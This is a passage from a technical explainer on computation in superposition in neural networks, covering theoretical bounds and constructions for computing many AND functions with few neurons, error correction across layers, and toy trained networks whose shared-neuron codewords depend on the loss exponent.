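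In this comparison, one n-by-n matrix holds all the weights, at 8 bits each. A million outputs in a prescribed order need 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 million weights, so n is about 1,500. A billion outputs need 28.5 billion bits, or 3.6 billion weights, so n is about 60,000. The storage figures below are for ten active features and a threshold of 1/2, as before. The last column, explained further down, is an estimate of what an explicit method needs just to move features to new positions.

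| Features | Storing, right on most inputs | Storing, right on every input | Computing, lower bound | Moving features, known method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,100 | 11,000 | 1,500 | 28,000 or more |
| 1 billion | 1,700 | 17,000 | 60,000 | 1.3 million or more |

At a million features, the requirements for storing and computing are of similar size. If the computing network is also allowed to fail on 7% of its test inputs, its requirement falls to 1,400. Below roughly half a million features, storage has the larger requirement. At a billion, the computing requirement is about 36 times the storage requirement.

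The word "exponential" refers to how many more features a network of fixed width can store than compute. With 10,000 dimensions, a random code could store around 10^54 features under these assumptions, while the counting bound limits computed features to about 34 million. But no network needs 10^54 features. For the number of features a large model might plausibly have, computing them takes between one and a few dozen times the width that storing them does.

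The figures also vary considerably with the assumptions. With 100 active features instead of ten, storage takes ten times as many dimensions, but the lower bound for computing does not change. If the weights must also encode which million of all the possible pairs of a million inputs to use, the bound rises from 1,500 to 2,200. In a typical language model, an MLP layer has two matrices and four times as many neurons as input dimensions. It therefore has eight times as many weights as one square matrix, which lowers the required input width to about 540 for a million outputs and 21,000 for a billion.

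### A method that comes close to the bound

A lower bound shows only that fewer neurons are not enough. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs with on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons, which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of only √(log m′). Both the inputs and the results are in superposition in these networks.

In the simplest case, each input feature has a random set of about log m neurons, and all of them are at 1 when the feature is on. Averaging over the set gives back the feature's value. The weights route both inputs of each AND to that AND's own random codeword, which the paper calls its output channel, and the neurons there compute the AND as in the athletes' network. The next matrix averages over each channel and writes the result onto a fresh random set of neurons, ready for the next layer. (Small trained networks turn out to use output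 channels too.)

Reading and routing are both weighted sums, so one can multiply their matrices together in advance to get a single n by n matrix. The network therefore never explicitly reads out all m features, which would produce more numbers than it has neurons. This also means that no ReLU can act on the features while they are separated, so all the noise reduction has to happen in the compressed form.

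A rough calculation shows where √m comes from. Suppose one feature is on and each feature uses c neurons. An absent feature shares c²/n of its neurons with the active one, on average, so it reads about c/n instead of 0. If the next matrix moves every feature to a new set of neurons, each neuron receives about mc/n of these false readings, for a total noise of mc²/n². A threshold can remove this noise if it stays below 1/4, which requires n = 2c√m neurons. If c is the natural logarithm of the number of features, this is 28,000 neurons for a million features (c = 14) and 1.3 million for a billion. The real requirement is higher because some neurons receive more noise than the average.

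Inputs that appear in many ANDs are a problem here too, because two of them will share many neurons by chance. If each appears in m′^(1/4) ANDs, or about 32 when there are a million ANDs in total, the number of neurons shared by chance is about log m′, which is still tolerable. For pairs in which both inputs appear in more ANDs than this, the construction gives each input a random set of neurons that doesn't depend on which inputs it is paired with, as in the universal AND network. Pairs with only one such input need a mixture of the two schemes. If an input appears in more than √m′ ANDs, a special neuron also has to detect when two such inputs are on together and shut down this part of the layer, which would otherwise fill with noise.

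That shutdown only works when at most two inputs are on. For v active inputs, the paper's construction uses many copies of the network, each leaving out a random half of the inputs, so that every pair of active inputs appears in at least one copy without the other active inputs. The number of copies grows like v2^v log m. For ten active inputs and a million features, that is over 100,000 copies if the unstated constant is 1, and the layer would need far more than one neuron per AND. Most of the construction works for any fixed number of active inputs, so a better treatment of the busy inputs might make the copies unnecessary. Nobody has yet shown that a layer of about 1,500 neurons can compute a million ANDs when ten features are active.

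### One fixed task can be cheaper

The bound applies to a family of tasks as a whole and does not constrain any single task in it. An architecture designed for one particular order could have that order built in, so its weights would not have to specify it.

This explains how Hänni and colleagues can compute all pairwise ANDs with fewer neurons than the bound seems to allow. For a given number of inputs there is only one all-pairs task, so the weights don't have to specify which task to compute. A million inputs have 5 × 10^11 pairs, and the bound for that many ordered outputs would be about 1.5 million neurons. Their construction for overlapping inputs needs only about 1,000, before logarithmic factors and the accuracy term. Shi and colleagues reject another explanation, that one result allows approximate answers and the other requires exact ones. Applying a threshold makes any answer with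 an error below 1/2 exact, so that difference cannot account for the gap.

All 5 × 10^11 ANDs are readable in the sense that a read-off vector exists for each. But a later layer that uses a particular million of them, in a particular order, must still encode that choice in its own weights, which takes about 39 bits per AND. If every AND had its own output dimension, the read-off matrix would have m′ rows, and so would have plenty of weights to encode the choice even with very few neurons. Square matrices don't have these extra weights.

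A later layer could adapt to any order of outputs, so a prescribed order may not be necessary. Dropping the order hardly changes the error-free bound, but it greatly weakens the bound that allows errors. Without errors, choosing a million pairs from those 5 × 10^11 in no particular order still takes about 20 million bits. With errors allowed, the proof for unordered outputs gives only about 0.18 bits per AND, which corresponds to 150 neurons for a million ANDs.

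Whether any of this constrains a trained language model is less clear, because a trained model is one function. Adler and Shavit suggest considering everything the same architecture could have learned. They imagine training it on different shufflings of one text of r words. If sufficiently different shufflings always produced different models, the weights would need about r log r bits. They don't try to prove that different shufflings would produce different models, and the premise seems doubtful to me as stated. Shuffling destroys nearly everything except how often each word occurs, so two shuffled texts might well produce almost the same model unless the model memorizes them.

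The paper also presents the bound as a limit on how far one can compress a model. Shi and colleagues point out that using the bound this way would require showing that the model's tasks meet its assumptions.

### Why readings are never exact

No arrangement of directions removes the reading errors that one layer passes to the next. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, work out the smallest possible average. Take any m directions in d dimensions and any read-off vectors, scaled so that each feature reads 1 when it alone is on. The average squared error that one active feature causes in another's reading is then at least

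(m − d) / (d(m − 1)).

The proof uses an m-by-m table that records how much each feature contributes to the reading of every feature, with ones on the diagonal. Because the readings pass through only d dimensions, the table has rank at most d. Its diagonal sums to m, so its squared entries must sum to at least m²/d. The diagonal contributes m to that sum. The off-diagonal entries are the errors, and their squares must therefore sum to at least m²/d − m.

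For five features in two dimensions, the formula gives 0.375. The pentagon's overlaps, 0.31 and −0.81, have an average square of exactly 0.375, so no other arrangement does better on this measure. For a million features in 1,100 dimensions, the formula gives about 0.0009, which means a typical error of 0.03 from each active feature and about 0.1 from ten. The readings are therefore always somewhat wrong, but a threshold of 1/2 is about five times the typical error from ten active features, so the same layer can still give exact yes-or-no answers.

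Seven random codes tested in the paper came within 0.05% of the minimum without any training, so a trained network that comes close has not necessarily learned a clever arrangement. A code rises above the minimum when its features share the dimensions unequally. For example, if one of five features has one of two dimensions to itself and the other four share the second, the total squared error is 12, compared with 7.5 for the pentagon, even though one feature has no interference.

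Trained dictionaries of features show some inequality. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released matrices, of which 16 were output matrices of MLP layers and 24 came from sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. All 40 were above the minimum, by between 0.6% and 20%. Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialized copy of a model stayed within 0.7% of the minimum, so most of the excess seems to come from what the model had learned. The excess is modest, since 20% in squared error is about 10% in the error itself.

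The trained matrices differ more from random codes in the worst case. Once enough features are active, at least one feature cannot be recovered by any weighted sum with a threshold. All the trained matrices reached that point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than a random code of the same shape. This limit depends only on the worst feature, with the least favourable values for the others, so it is weak evidence about typical inputs.

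In small networks trained for the purpose, the code depended heavily on how training penalized errors. Penalizing the square of each error produced codes at 19 to 32 times the minimum, and the worst feature couldn't be recovered even at the lowest level of activity. Penalizing the fourth power produced codes practically at the minimum. The number of active features these codes could handle in the worst case grew with width, from about 4.5 to 10.5 in the widest networks (400 neurons).

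### How errors grow, and how a layer can remove them

In a deep network, each neuron combines readings of many features from the previous layer, including their small errors. If every layer triples the typical error, an error of 0.01 becomes 0.81 after four layers, which is too large to tell yes from no. Hänni and colleagues warn that chaining their AND layers directly may make errors grow exponentially.

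Their remedy is to put an error-correction layer after each AND layer. This layer computes nothing new. It takes m features stored with some error and stores the same features again with less:

1. Each feature gets a random set of about √d neurons, and each connection has a random sign, plus or minus.
2. The layer reads every feature approximately and writes it onto its neurons.
3. A staircase-shaped function, built from ReLUs, rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

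If the reading errors shift a neuron by less than 1/3, the rounding removes the shift completely. The remaining error then comes only from overlaps between the new sets of neurons, and is about 1/√d regardless of the size of the incoming errors.

This condition determines how wide the layer must be. Each neuron connects to about m/√d features, and their reading errors have random signs, so together they add up to about √(m/√d) times one error. To work repeatedly, the layer must be able to correct errors as large as those it leaves behind, which are of size 1/√d. The combined shift is then √(m/d^1.5), which stays small only if m is well below d^1.5. So d must be at least about m^(2/3), as the paper's abstract states. A network of this width can carry out any sparse yes-or-no computation whose number of steps is at most a fixed power of m, using twice as many layers as there are steps.

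At realistic layer widths, it matters how far the number of features, m, must fall below d^1.5. To get all the neurons right on most inputs, the typical shift should be about a fifth of the 1/3 that rounding tolerates. By this rough estimate, m must be less than d^1.5/225, which is more than d only if d exceeds about 50,000. A narrower layer would have no room for superposition if every neuron had to be rounded correctly, but a feature can still be read when a few of its neurons are rounded badly, because the reading averages over many. The width required by the theorem also grows with the square of the number of active features. For a million features with ten active, m^(2/3) × 100 is a million neurons, or one per feature, even before the logarithmic factors are included.

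The result also excludes a negligible fraction of inputs, and Shi and colleagues note that the argument for deep circuits is a proof sketch with draft supporting material. Small changes to GPT-2's activation vectors often barely affect its output, which gives some indirect support to the general idea of correction.

Adler and Shavit keep errors from accumulating with a simpler kind of rounding. In their code every neuron should be at either 0 or 1, and their construction guarantees that its value before rounding is below 1/4 or above 3/4. Two ReLU steps then restore the exact value, first computing y = ReLU(x − 1/4) and then 1 − ReLU(1 − 2y). An x of 0.2 gives 0, and an x of 0.8 gives 1. Digital circuits work on the same principle, with each gate correcting small errors in voltage. Since no error remains after rounding, any number of layers can be chained. When building a layer, one can also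 check it on every pair of active inputs and draw new random sets if any pair fails.

Their code needs only about √m neurons, up to logarithmic factors, instead of m^(2/3), because it gives each feature far fewer neurons. An active feature slightly disturbs the readings of most other features when each feature has a set of √d neurons, but leaves most of those readings exactly at zero when each set has log m neurons. Both methods depend on knowing in advance which values are correct, so neither could clean up a feature that may take any value between 0 and 1.

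### Many small networks in one large one

A network that handles graded values would be closer to a real one. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel of Apollo Research replaced the AND gates with small networks, each of which can perform any task. They tried to fit T of these into one large network when only k are active on any input.

The small networks share the large network's M neurons and its residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Each neuron of a small network has about log M copies among the M neurons, and later weights average over the copies, so a few misfiring copies cause little error. Sharing the residual stream causes more error. Each small network gets a few random dimensions of it, and these dimensions overlap with those of other small networks, so each one also reads traces of the others' inputs.

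By their calculation, fitting T small networks of n weights each, with k active at a time, takes about k × T × n weights, up to logarithmic factors, so the number that fit depends on the large network's number of weights. For example, a layer with 10,000 neurons and a residual stream of 2,500 dimensions can fit 25,000 small networks, ignoring logarithmic factors, if each has ten neurons and ten dimensions and ten are active at a time. Only 1,000 would fit if each had its own neurons. The post concludes that there is "no superposition in parameter space", meaning that although a network can have more features than dimensions, it cannot perform more separate operations than it has weights. This is Adler and Shavit's limit again, and it again arises because each operation takes some bits to specify.

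The calculation was wrong for networks with several layers. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, found that errors grow out of control in the original framework and changed the construction to prevent this. The original argument relied on each small network, or circuit, tolerating a certain amount of noise. That may be reasonable for a circuit working on a real input, but most circuits are inactive and receive only noise. According to *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the leading error in the new construction is signal leaking from active circuits into inactive ones. Unless the leak is suppressed, an inactive circuit processes it as if it were an input and writes the result back into the residual stream.

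In the corrected construction, each circuit uses only a small fraction of the large network's neurons. Linsefors expects the same of roughly any scheme that computes in superposition over several layers. The two codes for yes-or-no features fit that expectation because they use √d and log m neurons per feature. Dense codes may therefore suit a single layer better than a deep network.

Using small sets of neurons also limits how many circuits fit. In a follow-up post, *Rotations in Superposition*, a signal spread over six pairs of neurons marks each circuit as active, and no two circuits may share more than one neuron. One author explains in the comments that using more than six pairs would have broken this rule, on which the error calculation depends. Any rule of this kind leads back to a quadratic limit on the number of circuits. If each circuit uses six of N units and no two circuits share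 more than one, each circuit takes 15 pairs of units that no other circuit can use, so at most N(N − 1)/30 circuits fit, or about 8,300 for 500 units.

A commenter suggested using extra neurons to record early which circuits are active, before the noise accumulates. That would take one more neuron per circuit, which is practical only if the circuits are much larger.

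## Does training produce computation in superposition?

The constructions for universal AND show that suitable weights exist, but a trained network gets its weights from gradient descent, which adjusts them in small steps to reduce a loss, the average size of the network's errors. In small networks, training sometimes produces functions that share neurons. Whether it does depends on how the loss penalizes errors, and the best-known example turned out to have a different explanation.

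### Absolute values on forty neurons

The absolute-value network of Elhage and colleagues was the first trained example of computation in superposition. With six hidden neurons for three features, the trained network used the obvious solution of two neurons per feature. At that rate, 40 neurons can serve only 20 features. When a 40-neuron network was trained on 100 features of intermediate sparsity, the most important features mostly had their own neurons, and some of the other neurons were highly polysemantic.

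They examined one such network in detail. Most of its weights computed absolute values in the obvious way, but in each of two pairs of neurons, the first neuron handled two features with unequal weights. For features a and b, let this neuron compute h = ReLU(2a − b/2). The output for |a| receives h/2 and the output for |b| receives 2h. If b is −1 and a is absent, h is 0.5, so |b| correctly receives 1 and |a| receives an unwanted 0.25. If a is 1 and b is absent, h is 2, so |a| correctly receives 1 but |b| receives 4 instead of 0. With equal weights, each feature would cause an error of 1 in the other's output, so the unequal weights reduce the error in |a| and increase the error in |b|.

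The second neuron corrects the error by inhibition. It fires when a is positive and subtracts from the output for |b|. If it subtracts 5, the output for |b| is 4 − 5 = −1, which the final ReLU turns into zero. The inhibition also wrongly makes the output for |b| zero when a is 1 and b is −1, but sparse inputs make that combination rare.

Inhibition of this kind works only because every output has its own ReLU, so the network is not a clean example of computing 100 nonlinear functions with 40 nonlinearities. Its loss is also a poor guide to how many of the 100 it computes well. In training, each feature's errors counted 0.8 times as much as those of the feature before it, so the first 20 features carried about 98.8% of the total weight. A network that computed those 20 exactly and ignored the other 80 would have a very low loss. Elhage and colleagues also point out that comparing losses at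 different levels of sparsity does not measure the benefit of sharing, because changing the sparsity changes the task.

### A hundred ReLUs from fifty neurons

A cleaner test would weight all features equally and have no ReLUs at the output. Braun and colleagues built such a network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) to test parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler components. The network has 100 features, each of which is usually zero and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix writes them into a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. Fifty ReLU neurons read from the stream and add to it, and the transpose of the same matrix reads off the 100 outputs. The correct output for a feature with value x is x + ReLU(x). The residual stream already carries x, so the neurons only have to add ReLU(x).

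As a baseline, 50 neurons that are not shared between features can compute 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignore the other 50. An ignored feature causes no error when it is negative, since its ReLU is then 0, and an average squared error of 1/3 when it is positive. The average error is therefore 1/6 per active ignored feature, and 1/12 ≈ 0.083 per active feature when the 50 computed exactly are included.

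On sparse inputs, the trained network's loss was below 0.083. The network also treated the features alike, using several neurons for each one and responding at about 70% of the correct strength. This looked very much like computation in superposition.

### What the residual path added

Bhagat and colleagues offered another explanation in a workshop paper of December 2025. The 100 feature directions in the residual stream are only nearly perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so a feature with value 1 also adds about 0.03 or −0.03 to each of the other 99 outputs before the neurons do anything. In matrix form, the residual path returns x − Mx instead of x, where the entries of M are these overlaps with their signs reversed. To get the right output, the neurons must therefore produce

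ReLU(x) + Mx.

The second term mixes every input into every output. The experiments showed that the low loss depended on this term, even though it looks like something extra for the neurons to compute.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network on this target directly, which let them vary M. The network beat the baseline on sparse inputs with the M from the original network or a random M of similar size, but not with M = 0. As they scaled up a random M from zero, the loss fell until the typical entry was about 0.03 and then rose again. When they continued training a network that had been trained with mixing, but now with M = 0, its loss went straight back to the baseline. The solution therefore depended on mixing to work, and mixing had not only helped gradient descent find it.

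The trained weights suggest how mixing can lower the loss. Sharing neurons normally adds small unwanted amounts to other outputs. If the target also includes small amounts on other outputs, the neurons can be arranged so that part of this interference matches the target. Consistent with this, the strength of each input's effect on each output through the neurons correlated strongly with the corresponding entry of M. The neurons also read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions in which M was most positive, and made little use of the other 50.

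Bhagat and colleagues hedge their title with "probably", and part of the mechanism is still unexplained. They built weights by factorizing M, without training on the task. These weights beat the baseline and reproduced the general shape of the curve, but they had higher loss than the trained network's weights and were less sparse. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single training runs without error bars. The result at M = 0 is still strong evidence that the trained network's low loss did not come from computing 100 ReLUs on 50 neurons, because the loss should then have stayed low when the task consisted only of those ReLUs.

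### Why squared error does not reward sharing

With M = 0, the network went back to handling half the features. An example with two features and one neuron shows why squared error doesn't favor handling more. Suppose one feature is active at a time, with value 1. The neuron can reproduce the first feature exactly and ignore the second, or it can respond to both and send half its output to each, so that both outputs are 0.5 whichever feature is active.

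| Arrangement | Errors when the first is active | Errors when the second is active | Average sum of squares | Average sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature served | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neuron shared | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Squaring the errors gives a tie, because one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 0.5. With any exponent above 2, sharing gives a lower loss, because the one large error adds more than the four small ones combined.

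The tie extends to 100 features and 50 neurons. If the neurons have no biases and one feature is active with a positive value, every output is proportional to that value. The proportions form a 100-by-100 table, which would ideally have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because everything passes through 50 neurons, the table has rank at most 50, so its total squared error relative to the ideal is at least 50. Handling half the features and ignoring the rest gives an error of exactly 50, so no arrangement of the neurons can do better on inputs with one active feature.

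Borobia and colleagues give a lower bound on the interference between features that share neurons. If 100 features pass through 50 neurons and each feature's output is 1 when only that feature is active, the squared errors that an active feature causes in the other 99 outputs add up to at least 1 on average. Scaling every output by a factor g below 1 reduces those errors but makes the active feature's own output too low by 1 − g. The total squared error is then at least (1 − g)² + g² on average, which is smallest at g = 0.5, where it equals 0.5.

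This explains why sharing does not reduce squared error. It does not explain why, in the experiments with sparse inputs and no mixing, training on squared error ended with half the features served rather than with a shared arrangement that does equally well. Inputs with several active features could favor the first outcome, and so could the path that gradient descent takes from its starting weights.

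### Training on the fourth power

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, by Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim, followed in July 2026. Heimersheim also co-authored both earlier papers, so this dispute is largely one group revising its own result. The paper removes the residual path, which sets M to zero, and trains on the fourth power of the error. The network has 100 inputs, 50 ReLU neurons without biases, and 100 outputs that are weighted sums, so the neurons are the only nonlinearity. Each feature is active on 2% of inputs, so about two are active at a time.

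This network still handled only half of the 100 features when trained on squared error, but it handled all of them about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. The standard deviation of the error across features was 3% of the mean with the fourth power, compared with 99.9% with squared error. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave similar figures to the fourth power, with little variation over ten random starts, so four doesn't seem to be special.

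The evenness figure measures each feature only on inputs where it is positive, so it leaves out false readings of absent features, which cannot be negligible. The trained network's outputs have about 81% of their proper strength, and at that strength the bound above gives a total squared error of at least 0.19² + 0.81² ≈ 0.69 per active feature of value 1, compared with 0.5 for a network that computes half the features and ignores the rest. The trained network therefore has the larger total squared error, but none of its individual errors is large. If the interference is spread evenly over 99 outputs, each is wrong by only about 0.08, which a later threshold could remove, whereas no threshold can recover a feature that the other network ignores.

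The same reasoning roughly predicts the 81%. If interference is spread evenly, the sum of fourth powers is (1 − g)⁴ + g⁴/99, which is smallest at g = 0.82. The paper likewise explains the low outputs as a way to limit leakage into inactive features.

### Codewords in the trained weights

The weights are stronger evidence than the even error across features, which is only suggestive because the network with mixing had also treated its features alike. The weights from the features into the neurons fall into two clearly separated groups, around 0.34 and −0.02. Each feature has large weights to between five and seven neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features.

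When a feature is positive, its codeword neurons switch on and the others receive a slightly negative input, which the ReLU removes. When the feature is negative, its codeword neurons stay off and the others receive almost no input. The same neuron can therefore apply the ReLU for about eleven features. Two active features interfere when they share a neuron. For example, if each has five neurons, one of them shared, and the first feature is 1 while the second is −1, the shared neuron receives 0.34 − 0.34 = 0. Only four of the first feature's five neurons then switch on, so its output falls by roughly a fifth.

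If the codeword identifies the feature, moving activations from one codeword to another should change which feature the network outputs. The paper tested this for every pair of features i and j with codewords of equal length, by recording the activations that feature i produced on its codeword and placing them on the neurons in feature j's codeword. The strongest output was always j.

The output weights nearly match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, where the pseudoinverse is the linear map that comes closest to undoing a matrix. The whole network can therefore be described approximately by the codewords and three numbers: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it, and the scale of the output weights. A network built from this description had 1.13 times the loss of the trained network. Handling half the features perfectly and ignoring the rest gave 28 times the trained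 loss, or 26 times with a constant offset added for the ignored features. A random network gave 56 times.

Counting only three numbers in place of 10,000 weights slightly understates the length of the description, which also needs the list of codewords. Choosing five neurons out of 50 takes about 21 bits, or 2,100 bits for all 100 features. But the particular choice hardly matters as long as the overlaps between codewords are small and even, and a great many sets of codewords satisfy that. Random codewords of five neurons, adjusted so that every neuron had the same load and no two codewords overlapped more than necessary, reached 1.12 times the trained loss. Without the adjustment for overlap, the loss was between 1.67 and 1.90 times the trained loss.

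### What the description leaves out

The remaining 13% of the loss comes from details that the paper only partly explains. The large weights are not all equal, and making them equal raises the loss. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which probably compensates for their heavier load and accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But individual weights fitted to a designed code with equal loads varied almost as much. The trained output weights also differ slightly from the pseudoinverse in ways that lower the loss. Letting either the input weights or the output weights take their best individual values brings the loss to about 1.05 times the trained value, and closing the gap requires doing this for both.

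It is also unclear how far the result extends to larger networks and overlapping inputs. With 1,000 features, 500 neurons and a 500-dimensional embedding, the spread of the errors was 6% of the mean. It was 20% with the original 100 features embedded in 50 dimensions, so that the inputs were in superposition. The second case is closer to a layer inside a real network, but the evidence is weakest there because the authors checked only how even the errors were and did not look for codewords.

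The codewords resemble the sparse random connections in the theory of universal AND. Shi and colleagues warn against making too much of the resemblance, since the trained network handles graded values in a single layer, has no error correction and isn't guaranteed to work on every input. Despite these limits, the network meets the definition because it computes 100 nonlinear functions, none a weighted sum of the others, with 50 nonlinearities, and the swap test shows that the outputs depend on the shared neurons.

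### Dense circuits for every AND

Newgas trained a network on universal AND itself, and the result looks quite different from the sparse codes in the theory. In the main experiments, the network had 100 yes-or-no inputs, with three on at a time, and 1,000 hidden neurons. It had to compute 4,950 ANDs, one for each pair of inputs. A trained read-out layer of weighted sums produced the answers. Because nearly all pairs have both inputs off in any given example, Newgas weighted the errors so that the three groups of pairs, those with neither, one or both inputs on, counted equally.

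In the trained solution, every neuron reads every input. The weights take only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to their two weights. With a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off, the outputs of the four groups are as follows.

| x₁ | x₂ | Weights 0.1 and 0.1 | Weights 0.1 and −0.25 | Weights −0.25 and 0.1 | Weights −0.25 and −0.25 |
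|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last groups, subtracting the middle two and multiplying the result by 4 gives exactly the AND. Other weighted sums of the same four groups give other functions of the two inputs.

The third active input disrupts this for individual neurons by adding 0.1 or −0.25 to each, enough to switch many on or off. The read-out compensates by averaging over large groups. For any given pair, about 560 of the 1,000 neurons have two positive weights, about 190 fall into each mixed group, and about 60 have two negative weights. Every neuron contributes to every answer. Even with 4,950 neurons, one for each AND, training did not separate the functions.

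Newgas argues that training produces the dense code because its errors shrink faster as the layer grows. By that estimate, the dense code is better than the sparse construction when the number of active inputs is well below √d/log² m, for d neurons and m inputs. With 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, this threshold is about 1.5 (using natural logarithms and ignoring constants), so the formula cannot explain much about a network with three active inputs. Weight decay, which Newgas also cites, may matter more at this size. It penalizes large weights during training, and spreading a function over many neurons with small weights keeps that penalty low.

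This network computes enough functions per neuron to count as computing in superposition, but it is weaker evidence that training produces such computation. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the read-out, similar read-out weights appeared. The two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor. Random neurons already make the ANDs readable, as the theory predicts, and a read-out layer with 1,000 weights for each answer can extract them. Much of what training contributed was therefore in the read-out layer.

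### A network that works like a Bloom filter

The paper on fourth-power loss also describes concurrent work by Gibson (2026), in which a network has to identify which tokens (units of text such as words) are present in its input. Only a few are present at a time, out of a vocabulary much larger than the network's width. Each token present has its own positive strength, and the network must output the same value for all of them regardless of strength. Mapping varying strengths to a fixed value is a nonlinear function, and the network has to compute one for every token in the vocabulary.

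The solution resembles a Bloom filter, which records a set of items in a short row of bits. Each item has a few positions in the row, which are marked when the item is added. The filter reports an item as present if all its positions are marked. It always reports items that are in the set, but it can also wrongly report an absent item if other items have marked all its positions.

In the six-neuron network, Babe Ruth's codeword is neurons 1, 2 and 3, and Peyton Manning's is 1, 3 and 5. Together they mark neurons 1, 2, 3 and 5, which include no other athlete's full codeword, so the set is read correctly. Ruth and Michael Jordan together mark all six neurons, which is why that pair made all eight athletes appear to be present. Overlap between the codewords of items in the set helps here because they then mark fewer neurons. In most other forms of superposition, overlap between active features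 does harm.

In the trained network, each token has large weights to a scattered set of neurons, and the output weights use the same sets. The hidden layer evens out the activations, so a neuron has about the same value whether one or several active tokens use it. A token scores highest when every neuron in its set is active. The errors also fit this explanation. When the network wrongly identified a token as present, the sets of the tokens actually present together included all of that token's neurons.

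This network appears to meet the definition, although its last step helps separate present tokens from absent ones, much as the output ReLUs do in the absolute-value network. That step turns scores into probabilities, which greatly magnifies the differences between scores. The explanation of the mechanism has nearly the same gaps as the one for the fourth-power network. The large weights vary for reasons that are only partly clear, the output weights depart somewhat from the simple formula, and the trained network outperforms the designed versions.

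### Shared neurons where there is no shortage

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, asked whether gradient descent finds the output channels that Adler and Shavit used in their theoretical construction. Their main example is a network with 16 yes-or-no inputs, arranged in eight pairs, and 16 hidden neurons. The network's single output should be 1 if both members of at least one pair are on.

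The raw weights look random. But when the researchers put the two inputs of each pair side by side and kept only the neurons that raise the output, the two columns of weights in each pair were almost identical. For example, inputs 3 and 11 form a pair, and both have positive weights to the same six neurons, which make up the channel for their AND. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs and share only two such neurons. When both are on, they produce a weak false signal, which a neuron with a negative output weight cancels. That neuron responds strongly to inputs 3 and 4 together but hardly at all to 3 and 11, because its weights for the members of a true pair have opposite signs. The trained six-neuron name network combined the same two strategies.

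The weights alone are enough to work out the formula. Adler and colleagues paired each input with the one whose weights, ignoring signs, correlated most closely with its own. When the network had seen enough training data to perform well, this procedure nearly always recovered all the pairs.

The evidence for the mechanism is good, but the example does not meet the definition of computation in superposition. The network needs only eight ANDs and has 16 neurons. It also has only one output, so the ANDs don't need to be separately readable. Training could have avoided interference by giving each AND its own neuron, but one neuron was used for four of them.

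Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds overlapping channels because there are many more of them than separate ones. There are about 5 × 10⁸ ways to assign eight ANDs to separate neurons out of 16, but about 10²⁹ ways to give each AND some set of five neurons. Many of those sets would overlap too much to work, so the comparison is only suggestive, and they present the idea as a hypothesis. The hypothesis would also fit the finding that dense circuits persisted when there were enough neurons for every pair.

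A second experiment did test what happens when functions outnumber neurons. The networks had 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and the formula contained up to 64 ANDs of four inputs each. At all three sizes, errors on the training data began to build up when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. The task was deliberately hard, since every negative example contained three of the four inputs of some AND. Even so, the experiment gives little evidence that a trained network can compute many more functions than it has neurons without losing accuracy.

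### Other routes to a good result

A network can also beat a baseline without sharing neurons or using the mixing matrix. When at least a fifth of the features are active, the 50-neuron network has a loss below the baseline even with M = 0. Bhagat and colleagues found that it gives about half the features one neuron each and outputs a roughly constant positive value for each of the others, close to their average. The network has no biases, so it produces this constant by averaging over many active inputs. A hand-built version of this network matched or beat the trained one. An ideal constant would remove 37.5% of an ignored feature's squared error if every feature were always active, but less than 1% if each were active on 2% of inputs, so the trick matters only for dense inputs.

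A network can also appear to compute ANDs when its neurons compute none. With ten or more of the 100 inputs on, some of the networks that Newgas trained, mainly those with no more neurons than inputs, just added the two inputs to each AND and multiplied the sum by 0.4. This is the best fit that addition allows when the three cases (neither input on, one on, both on) count equally. The outputs are 0, 0.4 and 0.8, so anyone who scored them with a threshold of 0.6 would find every AND correct, but the nonlinear computation would come entirely from applying the threshold to each output.

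Measures of how features are arranged can mislead in a similar way. Random directions already come close to the lowest possible average interference, and Borobia and colleagues describe a useless code that reaches it exactly. The code gives the first 50 features perpendicular directions and the next 50 the same directions, so no decoder can tell a feature from its duplicate.

For these reasons, Shi and colleagues argue that comparing losses also requires checking the mechanism. Some checks are more informative than others. Looking at features one by one would not have revealed what the original 50-neuron network was doing, because it responded to all 100 features in much the same way. Setting M to zero did reveal this, because it removed the rival explanation and changed nothing else about the task. The codeword swap is more informative still, because it changes the neurons themselves and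 tests a prediction about which of the 100 outputs will respond.

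## Do language models compute in superposition?

Language models probably compute in superposition when they recall facts, but the evidence is indirect. Researchers have traced the recall of simple facts to nonlinear steps spread over many neurons and several layers. They have not counted the functions those neurons compute, so they have not shown that the functions outnumber the neurons. As late as June 2026, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) described the earlier evidence as only theoretical.

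### The argument from memory

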